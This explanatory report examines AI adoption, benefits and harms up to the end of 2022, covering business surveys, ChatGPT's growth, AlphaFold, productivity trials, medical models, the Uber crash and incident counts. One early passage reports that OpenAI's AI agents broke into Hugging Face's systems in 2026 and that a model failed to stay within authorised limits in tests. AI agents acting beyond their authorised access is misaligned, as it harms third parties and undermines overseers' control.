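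The penalty is hard to impose in practice. Stability AI's licence made users responsible for what they did with Stable Diffusion, and GitHub told people to use Copilot's code at their own risk. A court might not uphold such terms, but they show that developers tried to pass the cost of harm on to users. Customers also punished mistakes unevenly. ChatGPT and Galactica both invented facts, yet ChatGPT attracted a huge audience. Liability is weakest for the largest harms, which are the ones Armstrong and colleagues feared, because a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

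Concern for reputation also restrains some companies more than others. A small developer had much less to lose than Google, which had a profitable search engine to protect. Caution at the established company left room for a newcomer to release a system first, which then gave the established company a reason to follow. Chirag Shah, who researches search engines, told MIT Technology Review after Galactica's withdrawal that large companies feel they must release such systems because otherwise somebody else might.

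The events of 2026 are better evidence for the reply than anything from before 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had also abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

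OpenAI gave up time and a product during a fierce race, which the simplest version of the race model does not predict. The shelved release is the stronger evidence against that model, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the AI system. The training pauses followed a real attack on another company, so they show that OpenAI reacted to harm, not that it would have tested enough to prevent it. By then OpenAI also had far more customers and revenue to lose than in November 2022, and a small competitor without either might have chosen differently.

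## How widely was AI used by the end of 2022, and what good had it done?

OpenAI could release ChatGPT to the public in a day, but firms that want to use AI have to find a task for it, connect it to their records and train their staff. Estimates of the share of firms that had adopted AI by about the end of 2022 range from one in 25 to one in two. AI had changed one branch of biology and, in careful trials, sped up some office work, but it had no visible effect on national productivity statistics.

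### Why surveys of firms disagree

*The state of AI in 2022* (2022), by the consulting firm McKinsey, gives the highest figure, with 50% of respondents saying their organisation had adopted AI, up from 20% in 2017. Official statistics show much lower rates. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) gives 8% for firms in the European Union in 2021. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports just under 6% for 2017, based on a US Census Bureau survey. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.7% from a newer Census survey that began asking about AI in September 2023.

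| Source and period | Who answered | What counted as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2022 | 1,492 people worldwide, online | The organisation has adopted AI in at least one function | 50% |
| Eurostat, 2021 | EU firms with at least 10 people | Any of seven listed technologies | 8% |
| McElheran and colleagues, 2017 | US firms with employees | Any of five listed technologies, in producing goods or services | 5.8% |
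| Bonney and colleagues, September 2023 | US firms with employees | AI, in producing goods or services in the past two weeks | 3.7% |

The dates don't match exactly, but this matters little for Europe because the official figure barely changed around the end of 2022. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) puts the share of EU firms using AI at 7.65% in 2021 and 8.06% in 2023, before a jump to 13.48% in 2024.

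#### Firm size

Most firms are small, and small firms seldom used AI. Eurostat found it in 6% of firms with 10 to 49 people, 13% of those with 50 to 249 and 28% of larger ones. Small firms make up about 83% of the total, medium ones 14% and large ones 3%, so the overall share is

0.83 × 6% + 0.14 × 13% + 0.03 × 28% = 7.6%

A survey that reached equal numbers of small, medium and large firms would report about 16%, although no firm had changed its behaviour.

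McElheran and colleagues show the same effect in the United States. Most firms with more than 5,000 employees used at least some AI in 2017. Overall, 5.8% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 18% of workers. Many of those workers may never have used the technology themselves.

#### The people who answer

McKinsey surveyed individuals and weighted their answers by their country's share of world output. Large employers have more people who might reply, so Bonney and colleagues argue that McKinsey's figures should be compared with the employee-weighted ones. They also found that about 15% of respondents to McKinsey's 2023 survey worked in technology, media or telecoms, while the matching sector employs 2.6% of American workers. Construction firms, which rarely use AI, seemed to be missing.

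The mix of industries matters because technology companies adopted AI much earlier than others. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), 13.8% of businesses in the information sector used AI. But size and industry can't explain the whole gap, because only 28% of the EU's large firms and 25% of its information and communication firms used AI in 2021, about half of McKinsey's overall figure. People interested in AI may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

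#### The wording of the question

Two Census surveys from almost the same years show how much the measured share of firms using AI depends on the wording of the question. The survey that McElheran and colleagues used asked about machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles, without mentioning AI. A year later the Bureau asked about artificial intelligence by name and defined it. It found that 3.2% of firms used AI in 2016 to 2018, little more than half the earlier result. Bonney and colleagues point out that some voice-recognition programs and guided vehicles contain no AI, so the earlier survey probably counted firms that would not have called themselves AI users.

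McKinsey changed its definition of AI adoption twice. In 2017 an organisation counted only if it used AI in a core part of its business or at scale. In 2018 it needed only to have built one AI capability into a process or product, and the share that counted rose from 20% to 47%. The share was 58% in 2019 and then, under a third definition, 50% in 2020, 56% in 2021 and 50% in 2022. McKinsey's headline that adoption had more than doubled since 2017 is therefore based on answers to two different questions. There is better evidence that adoption levelled off after 2018, particularly for the last three years, when the wording stayed the same.

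McKinsey also defined AI broadly. In 2022, the capability adopters reported most often was robotic process automation, which repeats routine steps such as copying figures from one program into another and often involves no machine learning.

All these surveys can also miss AI that people use without noticing. A shop whose accounting software contains a trained model may honestly answer that it doesn't use AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a study from late 2024 in which about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, but only 36% realised it.

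The official surveys are the better guide to how many firms had deliberately adopted AI, and they suggest between 4% and 8%. McKinsey's 50% is closer to the share of larger, more technical organisations that were trying it in some part of their work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports an American share of 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, although the Bureau had just widened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function.

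### ChatGPT's first hundred million users

Individuals took up ChatGPT much faster than firms had taken up AI. It had a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years, according to ITIF's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023).

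UBS used website traffic data from Similarweb, a company that estimates how many people visit each site. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) reports an estimated 123 million different visitors in January 2023, 116% more than in December. Dividing 123 million by 2.16 gives about 57 million for December, which is the figure ITIF reports for the end of 2022.

These numbers are rough. Carr notes in *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* that Similarweb warns its data include estimates and extrapolations. Someone who opens ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop may be counted twice, while a family sharing one computer may be counted as one person. An error of 20% or 30% would not be surprising, but even then, tens of millions of people had tried ChatGPT within weeks.

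Trying a website is a long way from depending on it, and the UBS figures themselves suggest that most people were still trying. ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors on an average day in January. Over 31 days that makes 403 million daily visitors, so each of the 123 million people came on an average of

403 / 123 ≈ 3.3 days in the month

Some people must have used it every working day, which means many others used it only once or twice. People open a word processor or a search engine far more often than that when they rely on it for work.

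A proper survey found similar results. Pew Research Center (2023) questioned 10,701 American adults in mid-March 2023, when ChatGPT had been in the news for more than three months. It found that 58% had heard of ChatGPT, but only 14% had ever used it for entertainment, learning or work, according to infoDOCKET's summary, *Pew Research* (2023). That is roughly 36 million adults, including those who had tried it only once. By 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT and 49% used some AI chatbot, according to a Pew survey reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

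### What AlphaFold gave biologists

AlphaFold 2 is the strongest case of an AI system doing something useful that nobody could do before. The organisers of CASP14, the blind test that it won in 2020, scored predictions with the global distance test:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the program placed within 1 ångström of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and biologists consider a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory results. Its median was 87 on the hardest group of proteins, which had no known relative to copy from. The best score in that group two years earlier was below 60.

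In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted protein structures, including nearly every human protein. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of laboratory work had established the positions of 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold predicted the positions of 58% with confidence, and 36% with very high confidence. Many of the rest are in stretches of protein with no fixed shape, so they may have no single correct position.

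A year later DeepMind expanded the database to more than 200 million predicted structures, covering almost every known protein. Laboratories had determined about 190,000 structures by then. DeepMind reported that over 500,000 researchers had used the database. Mosalaganti, Obarska-Kosinska and colleagues (2022) combined AlphaFold's predictions with microscope images to model the human nuclear pore, a gateway of about a thousand protein pieces that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. Their model covered more than 90% of the pore's scaffold.

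The confidence scores made the database much more useful because biologists could see which parts of a structure to trust and which to check. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental data and concluded that biologists should treat them as valuable hypotheses, which speed up laboratory work but do not replace it. Biologists can also learn little from AlphaFold 2 about how a protein moves or what a mutation does to it.

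The benefit by the end of 2022 was faster research. No medicine that began with an AlphaFold structure had reached patients, and none could have, because testing a new drug usually takes many years.

### Trials with programmers and support agents

Language models were already making some people faster at work before ChatGPT. In the best-known test, run in May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 professional programmers through a freelance website and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They gave GitHub's Copilot to 45 of the programmers, chosen at random. A program counted as finished once it passed automatic tests.

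Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 56%. Random assignment makes it likely that Copilot caused the difference, but the size of the effect is much less certain because the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. The task also suited Copilot unusually well, since many people had published similar web servers and the programmers did not have to fit their code into an existing program. The researchers did not measure whether the code was secure or easy to maintain, and most of them worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

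Larger trials in ordinary jobs found a smaller effect. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined experiments with 4,867 programmers at three companies in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The earliest experiment began at Microsoft in September 2022. Programmers with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. This is a better guide than the web-server trial to what a company could expect, though completed tasks are only a rough measure of useful software.

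#### The support agents

The most informative study of the period, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covered 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a business-software company. From 2020, the company gave some of them an assistant built on a model from the GPT-3 family and trained further on the company's past conversations. The assistant suggested replies during the chat, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

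The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect = (change among agents with the assistant) − (change over the same months among agents without it)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as an easier month or a better product. It cannot remove every other influence, because managers decided who got the assistant first, but several ways of making the comparison gave similar results.

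Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, but the gains varied widely. The least skilled agents improved by around a third. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues think the assistant had learned the best agents' habits and helped beginners adopt them.

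A model as unreliable as GPT-3 could be useful in 2020 because a trained person read each suggestion before the customer did, the subject was narrow, and the company had a large stock of good answers to learn from.

Machine translation, an older language technology, had produced a measurable gain even earlier. In 2014 the online marketplace eBay introduced its own translation system for listings and searches, which buyers and sellers could benefit from without learning anything new. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) found that the system raised exports through the site by about 11%.

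### A machine that could diagnose eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness, but many patients never have the yearly examination they need. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten ordinary doctors' practices, where staff without specialist training took the photographs. An independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes for comparison, and the researchers had set the required accuracy in advance. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared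 90.7% of the others.

If 100 of every 1,000 people tested have the disease, the system will find 87 of them and miss 13. It will also refer 84 of the 900 healthy people to a specialist, so about half of those referred will be healthy. That is acceptable for screening, where a false alarm leads to one more appointment and the alternative is often no examination.

A later trial measured this benefit directly. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination during a normal clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. The system did not need to be better than a specialist to provide this benefit, because it examined patients during a visit they were already making.

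The technology nevertheless spread slowly. The United States had no general billing code for this kind of test until 2021. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a very large collection of American insurance claims and found roughly 15,000 for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease by mid-2023, in a country where more than 35 million people have diabetes.

An accurate model can still cause problems in use, as Google found in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use Google's system for the same disease in 11 clinics. It rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Patients with a rejected image had to travel to a specialist, whether or not anything seemed wrong. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

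### Medical models that did not help

#### COVID-19 scans

When COVID-19 spread in 2020, hundreds of teams trained networks to recognise it in chest X-rays and CT scans. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues searched for this work and found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020. They examined the 62 that met basic standards of reporting and quality, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

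The teams had worked quickly with whatever images they could find. Some used public collections that combined other collections, so the same picture could end up in both the training and test data. Several took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a set of children aged one to five. A network can score very well on such data by learning to tell adults from children.

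DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined how several models made their predictions and found that they relied on such shortcuts, including the letters that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray to mark left and right. The models' accuracy fell sharply on images from other hospitals. A similar problem had inflated benchmark scores, but these models' results could have decided who was isolated or treated.

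#### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the United States, offered its customers a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

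In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%.

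Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 843 of these and missed the other two-thirds. It also flagged more than 6,000 patients who did not develop sepsis, so only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it correctly flagged. Epic replied that a hospital should tune the model to its own patients before relying on it. That is reasonable advice, but it means hospitals could not expect a benefit from the model without tuning it first.

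Another sepsis system, TREWS, did better. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed its use in five hospitals, where doctors had to review each alert and record whether they agreed. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before treatment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a doctor confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. The result is encouraging, but it does not prove that the system reduced deaths, because patients were not assigned at random and doctors who respond quickly to alerts may give better care in other ways.

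### New abilities and slow integration

AlphaFold's benefits came almost entirely from its new ability to predict protein structures. Biologists already knew what to do with a structure and had software for viewing one, so they could use a prediction the day it appeared. Copilot was similar on a smaller scale, since its suggestions appeared in the editor programmers already had open, and running the code exposed many of Copilot's mistakes.

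In 2016, Google published a network that graded photographs for diabetic eye disease about as well as specialists, but patients benefited only after other people had run trials, trained clinic staff, obtained a regulator's permission and arranged for insurers to pay. The sepsis results also suggest that this practical work mattered, because the more promising ones came from hospitals that had built the alerts into doctors' routines. The support assistant relied on both GPT-3, which supplied fluent text, and the company's own records, which made the suggestions worth sending.

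Few firms had trained staff or redesigned their work to use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that, even in the winter of 2023 to 2024, half of the American firms using AI had changed nothing about how they operated in order to use it. About a fifth had trained staff, and a fifth had designed new ways of working. One in seven of these firms did not expect to be using AI six months later. Among firms with no plans to use AI, 81% said it did not apply to their business, and very few cited cost or regulation. Michael Chui of McKinsey thought adoption had levelled off partly because companies had expected it to be quick and had become discouraged.

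Faster research would not have removed most of these obstacles. A better image classifier in 2019 would have done little for a clinic with a dark examination room and no way to bill for the test. Faster research might have helped more with tasks that AI could not yet do at all, which is where AlphaFold made a difference.

### Why national productivity did not rise

If AI had made the whole economy more productive, output per hour should have grown faster. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* that American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, while neural networks were improving rapidly. Output per hour fell in 2022, although the aftermath of the pandemic makes that year hard to interpret.

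Simple arithmetic shows why even real gains would have been invisible. Suppose, generously, that 18% of employees worked for firms using AI, that AI affected a tenth of their work, and that it raised output on that tenth by 15%, as in the customer-support study. The gain for the whole economy would be

0.18 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.27%

Spread over five years, this adds about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. Statisticians often revise their estimates by more than that.

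National accounts also miss some of the benefit, because they mostly record what people pay for, and both ChatGPT and the AlphaFold database were free. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson put more weight on the delay between adopting a technology and benefiting from it. Factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but American manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the new machines. Measured productivity can even fall at first, because firms spend staff time on reorganisation, which the statistics count as a cost rather than an investment.

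The argument that AI's benefits were merely delayed is plausible, but no evidence from before 2023 could have disproved it, since a technology that will pay off later can look the same for years as one that never will. Businesses' own reports fit the simpler explanation that AI was not yet doing much. *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025) reports that, in a survey covering 2022, 58% of the American businesses using AI called it only "somewhat important" to their processes, while 59% of those using cloud computing called that "very important". The most common answer about AI's effect on the number of workers was that the number had not changed.

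## What harm had AI done by the end of 2022?

By the end of 2022, AI systems had played a part in road deaths, wrongful arrests, unfair treatment of patients and large financial losses. These harms, like AI's benefits, were mostly confined to particular places and groups of people, and none was on the scale of the disasters that some researchers feared. Two cases, a fatal crash in Arizona and a biased health-care algorithm, left enough evidence to trace what went wrong step by step.

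### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

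| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
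| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, which left plenty of time to stop, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It based each prediction on an object's earlier positions and on the usual goal of that type of object, such as following a lane. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

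#### Why the car did not brake

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking whenever avoiding a collision would take an abrupt stop. Uber wanted to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, and expected the employee to take over during that second, but the car did not warn her to do so. After the second had passed, the software could brake hard only if this would still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit Herzberg.

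The one-second delay is the most shocking detail, but it probably mattered less than the failed predictions. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to build up by only 5 m/s² each second. Starting from 19.3 m/s (43 mph), the car's speed after t seconds of braking would have been

v = 19.3 − ½ × 5 × t²

The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the danger. If it had braked immediately, it would still have hit her 1.2 seconds later, at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to about 24 mph. The software first classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 50 metres away. If it had predicted her path then, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, even under the original braking limits.

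#### The missing safeguards

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off when it took control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, also found that a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

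That left the employee to prevent the crash. She had a television programme streaming on her phone throughout the drive, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It also described this kind of inattention as a typical effect of supervising an automated system. She had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

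Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It removed the second person after installing a tablet that made it easier to record events, and told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no manager responsible only for the risks of road testing, and no formal safety plan.

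#### Would more time have saved her?

More testing of the same kind would probably not have helped. Uber's cars had already driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. That was far too few miles to learn much about the risk of killing somebody from an absence of deaths. Uber also already knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, since it trained its operators to watch for them.

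Within about six months of the crash, Uber had new software that, in the company's own simulation, recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This required no scientific breakthrough, and Uber could have done it before putting the cars on that road. The company lacked people whose job was to ask what the software would do when someone crossed in the wrong place. Haste still played a part, because Uber gave up the second operator to expand its testing.

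### The algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as regular contact with a nurse, to patients with complicated illnesses. They often choose these patients with commercial software that gives each person a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm, which affected millions of people. It compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital with their medical records.

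Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically selected the highest-scoring 3% for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people need more care, which raises their costs, but costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had less access. Their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

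As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year to treat in a white patient and $1,600 in a Black patient, and the programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000. A white patient qualifies with four illnesses, but a Black patient needs five. Even if the cost predictions were perfectly accurate, the programme would reject a Black patient with four illnesses and accept a white patient with the same number.

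At the hospital's threshold, 17.7% of the patients selected were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated what the share would have been without the bias by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the share to 46.5%. By that estimate, Black patients received 62% fewer places than they should have. The exact figure depends on using the number of chronic illnesses to measure need, but Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness than white patients with the same score. The study measured who was offered help, but not how many people became sicker or died without it.

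The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so even years of testing might not have exposed the bias if the developer checked only those predictions. The bias came from choosing cost as the thing to predict, and it was fairly easy to correct once someone looked. Working with the developer, the researchers found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

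This harm was also much harder to notice than a car crash. A patient who never gets a call from a nurse has no reason to suspect an algorithm, and each hospital sees only its own patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias because they had the scores, the algorithm's inputs and the patients' later health records, and outsiders rarely get all three.

### Other kinds of harm

| Harm | Case | Main cause | Would more time before use have prevented it? |
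|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest | Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software matched his driving-licence photo to an image of a shoplifter | Police relied too heavily on the match | Probably not |
| False accusations of fraud | The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families over childcare benefits, partly with a risk model that used nationality | Discriminatory criteria, harsh rules and poor oversight | Probably not |
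| Sexual deepfakes | In April 2018 people circulated a fake sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub | Intent to harm | No, only delayed it |
| Abusive chatbot | Microsoft's Tay posted racist remarks on Twitter in March 2016 | Users exploited a weakness that Microsoft had missed | Probably |
| Financial loss | The property company Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million in 2021 | Unreliable price forecasts and rapid expansion | Partly |

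Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he had nothing to do with. Better software would have made the mistake less likely, but searching a large collection of photos will always turn up lookalikes. If software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of ten million photos will produce about ten wrong matches. After the software matched Williams, Detroit police showed his photo to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft, and treated her choice as confirmation. They needed independent evidence, such as where he had been that day.

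The Dutch authority began using a risk model in 2013 to select benefit claims for closer inspection, but people and laws did most of the damage. Officials could demand a whole year's benefits back over a small mistake, and many families fell deeply into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Officials had not corrected the system after years of use, so it seems unlikely that a few more months of preparation would have led them to do so.

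Sexual deepfakes are fake images or videos that put a real person's face on someone else's body. The people who made the video of Ayyub wanted to humiliate her, and the software worked as they intended. Deeptrace, a company that tracked such videos, counted 14,678 deepfakes online in 2019 and classified 96% as nonconsensual pornography. Anyone could already download the tools for free, and a developer that had withheld them could only have delayed the harm.

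Tay is the clearest case for a slower release. Microsoft had tested the chatbot with various groups of users but had not foreseen that people on Twitter would deliberately teach it abuse. A trial with a few thousand invited users, some of them trying to break it, would probably have exposed the problem. The case is less clear for Zillow, whose forecasts failed when the housing market changed. A test might have had to run for years to include such a change, but buying fewer houses in the meantime would have limited the loss even with equally bad forecasts.

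Tay was also the least serious of these cases. Well-known cases like these make testing look less useful than it is, because many faults that testing caught never became public. Independent tests of the Epic sepsis model at a few hospitals, before hundreds adopted it, would have shown how many patients it missed. Extra time helps when developers use it to measure the outcome that people care about under realistic conditions, but it does little when the operator has chosen the wrong goal or the user wants to do harm.

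### Did AI incidents rise 26-fold?

A few cases cannot show whether AI was becoming more harmful, so writers often cite a count of incidents. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023), a chapter of Stanford's AI Index, reported 26 times as many new incidents and controversies in 2021 as in 2012. The count for 2021 was 260, which implies about ten in 2012. The chapter's summary describes a 26-fold increase "since 2012" and then gives examples from 2022, but the series stops at 2021 because entries for 2022 were still being checked.

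The figures come from AIAAIC, a public collection of "AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies". It began in June 2019 as a private project to understand the risks AI posed to reputations, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. Its organisers must have gathered the cases from 2012 to 2018 later, when many smaller ones had dropped out of the news. Ngo notes that older incidents may be underreported for this reason. Because the starting count was low, a few missing cases would also change the multiple considerably. If AIAAIC had missed just ten cases from 2012, the actual rise would have been 13-fold.

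Not every entry describes a harm, either. The form for submitting cases, AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, covers both demonstrable harm and disputes in which people felt a system was too secretive. One of Ngo's examples is a system Intel was developing to recognise students' emotions on video calls. Critics feared it would invade privacy and misjudge students, but Ngo does not report that it had harmed any. Another is the image generator Midjourney, which people criticised over copyright and artists' jobs.

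#### Use, harm and publicity

The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

The 26-fold rise in harms recorded in the database between 2012 and 2021 could mean that AI became more dangerous or less, because nobody knows how much the use of AI grew or how the share of harms recorded changed. If use grew tenfold and the recorded share doubled, harms per use would have risen by 30% (26 / (10 × 2) = 1.3). If the share tripled instead, harms per use would have fallen by 13%.

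A 26-fold rise in reported incidents over nine years is a doubling about every 23 months. Private investment in AI doubled about every 26 months over nearly the same period. Investment is a poor measure of use, but the similar growth rates show that reported incidents could have risen this fast simply because there was more AI. Harm would still have grown in that case, because ten times as much use at the same risk per use hurts ten times as many people.

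#### What other databases count

The AI Incident Database, a separate project, has a narrower definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors record public allegations without ruling on all of them. They leave out risks that have not yet led to an event (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*), so a biased hiring program that nobody has yet used is not an incident.

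Its counts are much lower than AIAAIC's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the number at under 100 a year until 2022, compared with AIAAIC's 260 for 2021. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives 123 for 2023, a rise of 32.3%, which implies about 93 for 2022. That edition also reports more than twentyfold growth since 2013. This does not clearly confirm the 26-fold figure, because the AI Index had switched databases between the two editions and both databases depend heavily on what reached the news.

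The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, the latest full year, up from 233 in 2024. A tracker run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, averaged 326 incidents a month over the half-year to January 2026. The OECD's tracker automatically collects news articles in several languages, while the AI Incident Database relies on human editors and mostly covers English-language media. Both are serious attempts to count the same thing, so the tenfold difference between them is a good reason not to rely heavily on either total.

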